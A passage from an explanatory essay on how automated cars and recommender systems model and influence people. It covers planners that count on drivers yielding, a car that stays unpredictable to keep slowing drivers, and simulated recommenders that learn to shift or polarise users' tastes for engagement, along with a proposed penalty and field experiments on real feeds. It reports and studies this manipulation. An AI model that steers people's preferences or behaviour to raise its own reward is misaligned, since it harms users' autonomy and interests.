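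They did not put either version in charge of a car, so the effect on safety is unknown. Stopping the leak also doesn't make a forecast a reliable guide to what the car can cause. If a driver waves someone in and the recordings contain only the cars' positions, a model could still learn that edging over makes drivers yield, when in fact the wave made the other car edge over. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), who built a model at Waymo that predicts traffic one step at a time, make the same concession in *MotionLM*. Their method prevents later movements from affecting earlier ones, but they don't claim that it learns causes, because the recordings may leave some out.

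A planner can also request forecasts for manoeuvres that no human driver in the recordings tried. Tang and colleagues suggest adding a detector for unfamiliar plans, so that the planner can't exploit forecasts that are not supported by data.

### Partners who don't behave like the model

Cooperative games make it easier to study what happens when a machine is wrong about its partner. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver soup. They trained some agents by **self-play**, in which each agent practised with copies of itself. They trained others with a model that had learned to imitate people from about eight recorded human games for each kitchen.

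The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves but much worse with a simulated human. In a study with 60 people, agents trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to go round in one direction. When a person came the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person gave way.

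This kind of error matters less when a machine is competing against someone. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent in a competitive game expects a score of 3 and gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it aims for 8 and gets 1 because its partner makes a mistake. Traffic resembles the cooperative game because both drivers lose if one wrongly expects the other to brake.

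A planner that has a human model can still do badly if the model is wrong. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that searched for nearly optimal actions, assuming its partner would act like a model trained to imitate recorded human play. When they paired it with a second simulated human, based on different recordings of the same game, the planner got stuck in loops and could do much worse than one that had the right model. They warn that an imitation model becomes unreliable in situations its recordings don't cover, and that reinforcement learning will exploit this.

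The human model could have helped only because it was erratic, which taught the agents to cope with a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely but don't rule it out. Later work suggests that variety does help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, and an agent trained on a range of conventions scored higher on average than an expert human partner had.

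Self-play causes a similar problem on simulated roads. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained driving agents for up to 100 billion steps. The agents almost never caused collisions with copies of themselves, but they caused about ten times as many among cars controlled by a simple car-following rule. More training didn't close the gap. On the most interactive scenarios, a self-play agent still had a higher overall score than the simpler planners, partly because it reached its destination more often.

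The researchers improved on the self-play agent by letting a cautious planner drive whenever it could find an acceptable plan. When it couldn't, the self-play agent proposed several actions, and the software checked each against a one-second forecast in which all other cars held their speed. The check therefore didn't count on anyone yielding during that second. This combination scored higher than the self-play agent alone in nearly every test.

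The same reasoning applies to a recommender or chat assistant that a developer trains against simulated users. If the simulation wrongly predicts that users will love some strange kind of reply, training will favour that reply, even if it would otherwise have been rare. Real users would soon expose the error by leaving or complaining, but with a car, the error may be exposed by a crash.

### Lowering confidence when people deviate

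A planner can also keep checking its human model against what the person in front of it is doing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from the usual assumption that people tend to choose actions that score well:

P(action) ∝ exp(β · Q(action))

Q is the model's estimate of how much the person values an action, and β determines how strongly the person favours actions with high Q. Researchers often interpret β as how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how far to trust the model, since a person who seems irrational may just be avoiding something the robot can't see.

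Suppose the robot's model assigns a person a value of 0 for walking straight ahead and −1 for stepping aside. With β = 3, the model gives stepping aside a probability of about 0.05. With β = 0, it gives both actions 0.5. The robot initially treats the two values of β as equally likely, so it predicts that the person will step aside with probability 0.27. If the person steps aside, the probability that β is 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and the predicted probability of another sideways step rises to 0.46. Because the forecast now covers a wider range of likely movements, the robot leaves the person more room.

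The researchers tested this with recordings of 48 walks by 16 people and a simulated drone that had to fly past them. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, adjusting β made little difference. When they walked round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that adjusted β usually kept further away from them than drones with a fixed high or low β, and also arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, it kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster.

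These results don't directly show that the method would make cutting in safe. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person doesn't react to the robot, so their drone never counts on anybody yielding. The robot's confidence in its predictions also falls only after the person has done something unexpected. In a merge, the first unexpected thing may be that the other driver doesn't brake, and lower confidence then helps only if the car still has room to go back.

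Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, use a similar idea in a planner that does count on people yielding. Their planner, **BIBeR**, works as follows:

1. It generates up to 128 possible paths for its own car and predicts five for each car nearby, with a probability for each. These first predictions ignore its own plan.
2. It goes through the cars in turn, starting with its own, and gives more weight to the paths that work best given what the others are likely to do.
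3. It repeats this ten times and follows the path that comes out on top.

In each round, the planner multiplies a path's weight by exp(c · R), where R is the path's score and c is the planner's confidence that reweighting predicts the driver well. It sets c by checking whether the driver's recent movements were closer to the reweighted prediction or to the original one. Suppose braking scores 1 point more than holding speed in every round. Ten rounds then multiply the odds of braking by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, if c = 1, but only by about 2.7 if c = 0.1. So if a driver hasn't been yielding as predicted, c falls and the planner returns to a forecast close to one that ignores its own plan.

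BIBeR scored 70.0 out of 100 on 30 difficult lane changes among simulated cars that had learned to drive from human recordings. A planner that chose from the same kind of paths without predicting reactions scored 63.4. Their scores for keeping enough time to avoid a collision were 86.7 and 66.7. But among cars that followed a simple rule, BIBeR scored 81.2 on the lane changes and the other planner scored 84.1. A version that first discarded paths that looked unsafe if everyone held their speed scored 84.5.

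The confidence mechanism can explain only part of this. When the researchers switched it off, the time to avoid a collision got worse, especially in the lane changes, but the other scores showed no consistent change. The mechanism also has a lot to correct, because the planner's model of other drivers is biased towards yielding. The planner scores their paths only on collisions and near misses, but scores its own car's path on progress and comfort as well. Slowing down therefore doesn't lower a modelled driver's score, and only the original forecast stops the planner from expecting every driver to slow down. When the planner updated its own car last, so that it adapted to the others, its performance dropped significantly.

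### Measuring how drivers respond

The remaining repair is to replace assumptions about drivers with measurements. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 people who drove through intersections in virtual reality. The participants met three types of automated car: one that always yielded, one that never did, and one that imitated human drivers' decisions.

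A **response map** uses the positions of both cars over the past few seconds to predict how hard a driver will brake or accelerate, allowing half a second for the driver to react. The researchers fitted a linear formula to the data instead of assuming that drivers choose the best response.

The maps differed between types of car. In one scenario, drivers braked when the yielding car or the humanlike car was close in front, but accelerated behind the car that never yielded, because it was soon out of the way. In another, they set off earlier when they met the yielding car. A planner that used one human model for every style of automated driving would miss these differences. Broaddus and colleagues conclude that a car can influence how people drive by changing its behaviour.

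The maps aren't yet accurate enough to show that a particular cut-in is safe. On a scale from −1 for full braking to +1 for full acceleration, all 31 maps had a mean squared error below 1, and most were well below it. An error below 1 is weak evidence of accuracy, because a formula that always predicted 0 would never exceed 1. Broaddus and colleagues haven't yet used the maps in a planner.

They also fitted separate maps to trials in which the human went first and trials in which the automated car did. A planner can't use these maps to predict who will go first, because it must already know that to choose between them. For the car that never yielded, the researchers dropped the trials in which the human went first because there were too few to analyse (10 of 195, or about 5%, by their counts). The maps for that car therefore leave out the drivers who matter most to a planner that intends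 to push through. The 5% figure is just above the rate of failing to brake at which cutting in stops being worthwhile, although going first at an intersection is not the same as failing to brake for a car that cuts in.

### What a more accurate model makes possible

All these repairs are meant to keep the car from acting on a false prediction that someone will yield. They don't give it any reason to avoid making people yield, and a better model can lead it to make them yield more often.

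Suppose 80% of drivers are attentive and fail to brake 2% of the time when a car cuts in, while the other 20% are distracted and fail 42% of the time. The average failure rate is 10%. A planner that uses only the average calculates an expected payoff of -5.5 for cutting in, so it waits for everyone. A planner that can distinguish the two groups calculates an expected payoff of 2.9 for cutting in on an attentive driver, so it cuts in on the attentive 80% and waits for the rest. The second planner predicts individual drivers more accurately and steers far more of them. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much braking burdens the attentive drivers, which neither planner takes into account.

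## Drivers who change their response over repeated encounters

A model of human drivers that is accurate today may be wrong in a month, because drivers learn how automated cars behave. Take the driver who loses 3 by braking for a car that cuts in and 100 in a crash. The leader-follower planner predicts that this driver will brake every time. But suppose the car always backs off when a driver refuses to brake. A driver who thinks this will happen with probability q expects to lose 100(1 − q) by holding speed, which is less than 3 once q is above 0.97. Few drivers would be that sure at a first encounter, so they would brake. After seeing the car give way a few times, they may stop braking for it.

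### Influence that faded within twelve encounters

Sagheb and colleagues tested whether people adapt in this way. Their automated car used the leader-follower planner and treated every encounter as a separate game. They rewarded it for slowing the participant down and penalised it for collisions. Each participant met the car 36 times, split evenly between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter as an animation, then chose to yield or try to pass. Another ten people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

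By the last encounter, the online participants were passing the car more often, and the simulator drivers were getting further along the road.

| Setting | Online: passing, first against last encounter | Simulator: progress, first against last encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = −4.58, p < 0.001 | t = −2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.84, p < 0.001 | t = −3.1, p < 0.05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.16, p = 0.248 | t = −5.6, p < 0.001 |
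| All three | Z = −5.80, p < 0.001 | t = −5.95, p < 0.001 |

Negative values mean that people passed less, or made less progress, in the first encounter than in the last. The statistics show that the changes were unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the changes were. The exception is the online roundabout, where the car had little influence to lose. People rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way.

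The simulator drivers might simply have become better at using the simulator. To guard against this, the researchers had them practise without automated cars until they consistently reached expert-level scores. This addresses improvements in steering and speed control, but the drivers could not practise getting past another car on an empty road. A comparison group that met a car with no reward for slowing them would have shown how much of the change came from practice at getting past another car.

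### Tracking how a driver's rules change

Sagheb and colleagues blame the fixed human model. They replace it with three equations:

1. driver's action = π(s, z)
2. next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)
3. next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

In the first equation, the driver's action depends on where the cars are (s) and on the driver's current strategy (z), such as driving defensively. In the second, the strategy changes with what the car and the driver have just done (a_R and a_H), following a set of rules (φ) such as "get defensive if the car merges in front of me". The third equation lets the rules change. After enough merges, the driver's rule may become "speed up if it tries to merge".

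The car can observe s but not z or φ, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible combination of z and φ and revises these probabilities after each of the driver's responses. It looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward over the series of encounters. A merge that gains a little now may therefore score badly if it would teach the driver to block the car later. The older planners are simplified versions of this one. Those that track a hidden trait, such as aggressiveness, let z change but keep φ constant. The leader-follower planner has no φ, and its z is just the driver's knowledge of what the car is about to do.

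In one simulation, the driver yields at first but becomes aggressive if the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. A crash makes the driver yield again. A car that merges every time can do so four times before the driver turns aggressive, while one that merges every other time could continue indefinitely. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed the simulated driver more than the leader-follower planner did and had fewer collisions. The test suited the new planner because its model already included both ways the simulated driver could behave.

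### A drone and a car that people couldn't predict

The researchers then tried the approach on eleven people, who walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while a drone flew across their path. When a participant and the drone met, one had to give way, and the drone reversed if the participant insisted on going first.

Solving the full equations can take too much computation, so the drone planned only one step ahead, with an added reward for keeping the person uncertain about its goals. It switched at random between backing off early and backing off only when the person came close. Over 25 encounters with each version, it spent significantly less time reversing (p < 0.001) than a leader-follower drone, which always backed off at the same distance. Some of this gain may have come from sometimes backing off at a shorter distance rather than from the uncertainty.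 The leader-follower drone reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09), so this study adds little to the evidence that influence fades.

In the second study, 20 people used the driving simulator with three automated cars, meeting each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the leader-follower planner, another used the same planner with random noise added to its steering and acceleration, and the third used the full framework. The third car held people back significantly more than the other two in both settings. It also had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

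Participants found the third car harder to predict than the other two and felt they changed their own driving more in response to it. The noisy car didn't keep its influence, so a little random movement is evidently not enough. A car's influence probably depends on whether people can work out when it will give way. In the example of cutting in, suppose the car doesn't give way one time in ten. A driver who holds speed then expects to lose 10, against 3 for braking. They should keep braking however many times they have met the car, because q never gets above 0.9.

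### A defence that the new planner overcomes

In the first studies, people learned within a dozen encounters to counter a car that was slowing them down, without being told how it worked. That is reassuring for anyone worried about manipulation, but the new planner removes this protection. In the driving study, the car scored higher when the participant made less progress, which lowered the participant's score. With the better planner, people lost points for longer, because the car's behavior was hard to read, the opposite of legible motion.

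Sagheb and colleagues present the framework as a way to regulate influence, and they warn that cars that keep merging in front of people may make those drivers more aggressive. The warning is reasonable, because a planner with a fixed human model can create bad habits without accounting for them, while a planner that considers later encounters has an incentive to merge less often. Losing influence can also be bad for people. If a car has to merge because its lane is ending, a driver who has learned to block it makes the road more dangerous. The same equations could also help a car keep a speeding driver at a safe speed, which is the use the researchers intend.

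However, the planner holds back only because the driver might retaliate, and that reason doesn't apply to a patient driver who keeps braking for years.

The restraint may also disappear in real traffic. The experiments involved one robot and one person, and the researchers leave open how to extend the method to more people. A city driver may seldom meet the same automated car twice but could meet the same software every day. If each car planned only for its own future encounters with that driver, it would predict almost none and would cut in as though the driver would not learn from it. Other cars in the fleet would then encounter a driver who had stopped yielding.

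### Habits picked up beside automated vehicles

Automated vehicles can also change how people drive when no planner is trying to. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2014), 30 people followed a car on a simulated motorway. They followed it more closely beside platoons with gaps of 0.3 seconds (about 8 metres at 100 kilometres per hour) than beside platoons with gaps of 1.4 seconds. They also spent more time less than one second behind it, which the researchers treat as unsafe. The effect didn't carry over from one kind of platoon to the other, so people may have been copying what they saw at that moment rather than forming a habit.

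Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles*, found something similar with 51 simulator drivers. When automated platoons were mixed in with other traffic, people drove much as usual, though they could not tell which cars were automated. When the platoons had their own lane, people followed more closely and accepted gaps up to 12.7% shorter when merging from an on-ramp. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which a barrier partly hid the platoons and following distances differed only marginally from normal, which fits the idea that people imitate what they can see.

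Average behaviour can change without anyone's habits changing. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of automated trucks in simulated traffic from 20% to 80%. As it rose, the proportion of following time that their 63 drivers spent within 1.5 seconds of the vehicle in front fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. But the proportion they spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%, and they left more room behind trucks throughout.

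If someone follows too closely 30% of the time behind cars and 5% of the time behind trucks, raising their time behind trucks from 8% to 48% lowers their overall figure from 28% to 18%, even though they treat each kind of vehicle as before. Chen and colleagues found no change in the gaps people left behind cars, or behind trucks, as the share of trucks rose. Their trucks kept longer gaps than Gouy's platoons, so people had less close following to copy. The average gap also shrank by 0.13 seconds with each drive, apparently as people got used to the simulator. Sagheb and colleagues' drivers may have changed in a similar way.

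### Taking advantage of cautious cars

Several studies have found that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. *Beyond behavioural change* cautions that something other than a change in drivers' behaviour may explain this. Researchers can test this by changing only what people believe about the car.

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on a quiet road in the Netherlands. The same professional driver drove the same car in every run, but in some runs the car had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and he kept his hands low on the wheel. The 18 participants waited at the roadside in their own cars and signalled by hand the last moment at which they would still pull out in front of him. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when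 they thought the car was driving itself, and after overtaking it they moved back in closer to its front. Good reports about how the car behaved led to closer encounters. A reputation for caution can therefore be enough to change how people treat a car, although signalling a gap is less risky than driving into it.

Evidence from real traffic is harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of nearby human drivers, all from Waymo's public recordings. The median gap was smaller in front of the Waymo (7.58 metres against 9.57), but gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were less common there (9.1% against 14.4%).

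Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car that won't contest the gap, or may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably. They interpret the speed of the cars cutting in as a sign of exploitation. The median car was 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo it cut in front of, compared with 3.8 for human-driven cars. But a car travelling faster than the one behind it is pulling away, so it can safely use a shorter gap. The researchers found that the difference remained among target vehicles travelling at similar speeds, but this doesn't rule out that explanation. They also acknowledge that the Waymo's tendency to leave more space ahead may have affected the gaps.

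In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a driver called Rojas says that she goes first at stop signs even when the Waymo has the right of way, explaining, "I know that automatic car is gonna stop". She predicts how the car will respond to her and acts on that prediction, much as an influence-aware planner does with a human driver. Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also found the cars overly cautious and easy to cut off.

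Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. The Wall Street Journal quotes a San Francisco driver who saw two of them change lanes together in a tunnel and compared one to an aggressive New York taxi driver. Assertive cars are probably harder for people like Rojas to exploit, but they also cause more trouble for drivers who never tried to take advantage of them.

### A car that punishes bullying

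A car could instead be assertive only with people who take advantage of it. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game in which a participant and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whoever started closer had right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents in each, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

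In the control group, the car was always cautious and reversed off the bridge to avoid a collision, even when it had right of way. In the other group, it did the same until the participant forced it to give up its right of way. In the next round, it crept across the bridge and blocked the participant for 18 seconds, sounding its horn. If the participant then respected right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

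To work out the punishment, the researchers limited the car in the leader-follower game to policies that leave the driver with no more than a set amount, here 2 cents. With a limit like this, the car can punish a driver without crashing or blocking the way forever. Without the limit, the car's best leader-follower policy in this game was to bully the human by always crossing first, whoever had right of way.

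About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. All 16 control participants who bullied it once did it again. One explained that "the other car was completely submissive". In the punished group, 14 of the 31 who bullied the car stopped after the first time (p = 0.0016). In the control group, 32% called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the punished group. The experiment can't separate the effects of the delay and the horn. Cooper and colleagues noticed that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car reacted as it did.

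This car's influence lasted because people learned what it would do. They could avoid the punishment by following a rule they already knew, and 85% of them called its driving fair. Sagheb and colleagues' car kept its influence while people found it hard to predict. That kind of influence is much harder to justify to the person being influenced.

Punishment would be harder in traffic than in the bridge game. A participant who bullied the car was always there for the next round, but a driver who pushes in front of a robotaxi will usually be gone by the next junction. If the car blocked whoever came along next, it would punish a stranger and everyone queuing behind them. To punish the right person, the fleet would have to recognise individual drivers and keep a record of their behaviour.

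## A recommender that shifts what its users like

Unlike a fleet of cars, a recommender can easily recognise its users, because they log in, and it may choose what each of them sees for years. That could be long enough to change what they like, as well as what they click on today. In the 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues simulate a recommender that learns to shift its users' preferences and propose a penalty to stop it.

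### Tastes as points on a circle

In the model, one list of numbers describes an item (x) and another describes a user's tastes (u). Engagement is u · x, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The simulation uses lists of two numbers, scaled so that each item and each user's tastes are points on a circle of radius 1. Engagement is then the cosine of the angle between them. A user at 130° has an engagement of 1 with an item at 130°, 0.5 with one at 190° and −1 with one at 310°, on the opposite side of the circle.

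At each step, the recommender shows a selection of items and the user picks one:

P(x) ∝ (share of x in the selection) · exp(β u · x)

As in Fisac and colleagues' model of people walking, a higher β means more consistent choices. Suppose half of the items in the selection match the user's tastes exactly and earn 1 when picked, while the other half are at right angles to those tastes and earn 0. A user with β = 1 picks a matching item 73% of the time, so the selection earns 0.73 on average. With β = 4, the user picks a matching item 98% of the time, and the average rises to 0.98. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on a person's tastes, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°, so the recommender can earn the most from people at 270°, whose choices are the most consistent.

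The simulated users' tastes also change. The researchers adapted an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to have, given what they expect to be offered. The users expect future feeds to exaggerate the current one. If a feed has 60% of one kind of item and 40% of another, they expect about 77% of the first kind in future. They then lean towards tastes that such a feed would satisfy, although they give 90% of the weight to their current tastes when they judge the result.

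Suppose a recommender has ten steps with an erratic user. If it serves the user's current tastes, it earns 0.73 per step, or 7.3 in total. If it first spends three steps on items that earn only 0.3 each but make the user more predictable, it then earns 0.98 on each of the remaining seven, for a total of about 7.8. A myopic recommender would never choose 0.3 over 0.73, though it may still shift people's tastes by accident. On a real platform, serving some tastes might also earn more because more content matches them, or because people with strong tastes click more than people with mild ones.

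### A penalty built on two baselines

Ordinary engagement uses the tastes a person has now. A recommender could replace someone's tastes completely and still get full marks, provided the person kept clicking. Carroll and colleagues therefore also score each chosen item by two other sets of tastes:

- **Initial preferences:** the tastes the user started with.
- **"Natural" preferences:** the tastes the user would have by now if a recommender had shown them random selections all along.

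Call the three scores E, E₀ and Eₙ. The penalised recommender maximises engagement minus a charge for each gap:

E − a(E − E₀) − b(E − Eₙ) = (1 − a − b)E + aE₀ + bEₙ

In the experiments, all three scores get equal weight (a = b = 1/3), so the penalty in effect rewards items that the person would also have liked with their old tastes and with their "natural" ones.

For example, suppose a user starts at 130° and would have drifted to 80° with a random feed. If the recommender moves them to 270° and they choose an item there, the three scores are 1, −0.77 and −0.98, for a total of −0.75. If it moves them only to 110° and they choose an item there, the scores are 1, 0.94 and 0.87, for a total of 2.81.

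Nobody can observe what a person's tastes would have been with a different feed, so the researchers estimate them. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network infers from later choices what tastes a user probably started with, then predicts how those tastes would have developed if the feed had picked items at random. It learns from the data how tastes change, but the researchers have to supply the formula for how people choose based on their tastes.

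### What the simulated recommenders did

Carroll and colleagues first trained and tested recommenders directly on the simulated users. Each score in the table is a total over ten steps, averaged over 1,000 runs, so the maximum score in each of the first three columns is 10.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial tastes | By "natural" tastes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
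| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning drove users away from their original tastes and gathered them in one region of the circle. It got the most engagement, but the items users chose were worth about nothing when judged by their original tastes. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. With the penalty, reinforcement learning kept users much closer to both baselines and got 30% less engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though it might not be slight for a company that depends on advertising.

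The combined score is a weak test of the penalty because it includes the penalty's own terms. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise exactly this sum, so its lead of 16.05 to 6.33 shows that the training worked but doesn't show that users were better off. No real people took part, and the researchers deliberately built an environment in which shifting users' tastes would benefit the recommender. The results show that reinforcement learning can find and use such an opportunity, but they don't show how often one exists on real platforms.

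A company would have to train on a learned model of its users, so the researchers also trained recommenders on the neural network's simulated users, then tested them on the original ones. Adding the penalty to reinforcement learning still raised the combined measure from 3.36 to 15.52, though it lowered engagement from 6.40 to 5.48.

The network was less reliable for judging how far a recommender had moved users from their "natural" tastes. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36, mainly because its estimates of those natural tastes were wrong. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a company that approved any recommender scoring above, say, 5 would have wrongly approved this one. The estimates could be worse with real data, because half of the training records here came from a feed that was random 80% of the time, and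 few platforms have similar data.

### Polarising readers to get more clicks

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender of political articles. For each of its 30 recommendations to a user, it chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles goes up on average, to a maximum of 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, while centrists don't change.

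Suppose each opposing article raises the probability by 10%. A recommender that shows the strong left user only left-wing articles can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. One that starts with seven right-wing articles can expect only 0.7 clicks from those, but they raise the user's probability to the maximum, so the remaining 23 articles bring in about 17 more.

The trained recommender found this strategy, spending roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, the second quarter showing them content from the other side, and the rest showing them content from their own. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users, including some not encountered in training, but gave the centrist what they already liked. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten steps and then used only the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Deliberately polarising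 users therefore added little reward in this setting, although training repeatedly produced that strategy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this **user tampering**. A recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it if recommendations couldn't affect users' later preferences. This definition covers the polarising strategy, but it is broad enough to also cover a music service that spaces out a listener's favourite songs so that they don't tire of them.

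The simulation also depends on an effect that Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote into it, based on earlier research in which seeing opposing views made people more polarised. Other experiments have found the reverse, so a real recommender that tried this strategy might lose clicks.

### Experiments on real feeds

Four recent field experiments changed what people saw at random and measured the effects.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment run with an Indian platform similar to TikTok. From February 2023 until the end of the year, the platform showed about two million users random posts instead of their personalised feeds, and kept personalised feeds for about six million others. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who read Hindi.

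In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026).

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week before the 2024 American election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). Some participants saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw more.

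*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for up to six months around the same election. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from a balanced list of outlets.

The table gives effects relative to each experiment's control group. "SD" is standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another. Degrees measure feelings towards a party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

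| Change to the feed | People | Use of the platform | Feelings about the parties | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts (India) | 231,814 | 35% less time | – | No difference found |
| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206 | Engagement up 0.14 SD | No effect | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759 | No significant change | No effect | No effect |
| Fewer hostile posts on X | 727 | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | – |
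| More hostile posts on X | 529 | No significant change | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party | – |
| Five alternative rankings | 9,386 | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | No effect on support for partisan violence |

Personalisation clearly keeps people on a platform, but Kalra found little sign that it changes their tastes. People given a random feed instead of a personalised one saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, meaning posts that software rated as abusive, many of them aimed at India's Muslim minority. They shared only 20% fewer, because they became 18% more likely to share each toxic post they saw. Using a model of this behaviour, Kalra estimates that showing people 1% fewer toxic posts reduces their sharing of such posts by only 0.16%.

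If tastes are that stable, a recommender has little to gain by trying to shift them. But a random feed isn't aimed at changing anyone, and a recommender that searched millions of possible feeds for ones that change people might find a few that shift tastes much more.

Piccardi and colleagues put short questions about emotions into the feed. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower, and those who saw more rated both higher by similar amounts. These emotional effects seem to have passed quickly, since a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in the emotions people recalled from the past week. That survey did show the change in warmth towards the other party. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a feed can change how people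 feel about each other without their realising.

The effect in Stray and colleagues' experiment is equivalent to undoing about two and a half years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But it is small, at 0.027 SD on their overall index, and was one of three significant results among ten planned outcomes. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Their well-being didn't change, and they rated their experience of social media slightly worse.

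The strongest evidence that a feed can change what people want comes from an experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues moved users to X's algorithmic feed. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also became 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They did not switch parties or become more hostile to the opposing party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties may be too rigid to shift in a few weeks.

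Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. While it was on, it had led people to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they had found through it. That would explain the difference, but participants had chosen their original feed themselves, so those who had picked the chronological one could also have been easier to influence for some other reason.

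Kalra's survey of over 8,000 people was precise enough to rule out differences of 5 points in political attitudes, so it would probably have detected the larger effects found on X. But it also measured the effect of switching an algorithm off, and the two experiments agree on that. The explanation for the X result doesn't apply to the Indian platform, though, because people there rarely follow accounts.

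None of these experiments shows a recommender shifting people's tastes *because* the shift increases engagement. X's algorithm increased engagement and changed attitudes, but it may have promoted conservative posts just because they got clicks. To apply Ward and colleagues' test for intention, researchers would need to know whether the algorithm would have shown the same posts to people whose attitudes couldn't change. X's algorithm apparently wasn't maximizing the time people spent on the platform either, since most of Stray and colleagues' alternatives increased it. The simulated recommenders, by contrast, found and used whatever raised their score.

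### Is a random feed natural?

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a user with someone who could see and absorb everything on offer and decide freely what to like. No such person exists, so they use a random feed as the baseline, which at least keeps the recommender from choosing what the user sees. The choice of baseline matters as much here as it did for the courteous car, and a random feed has several problems.

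In the simulation, random selections also shifted people's tastes, mostly towards 80°. The researchers had made people more predictable there and at one other point, so the "natural" tastes partly reflect this design. They also spread the content evenly around the circle, but on a real platform, a random selection would contain more of whatever creators post more often. Stray and colleagues note that creators adapt to what the ranking algorithm rewards, so a random feed could still carry the influence it is supposed to remove.

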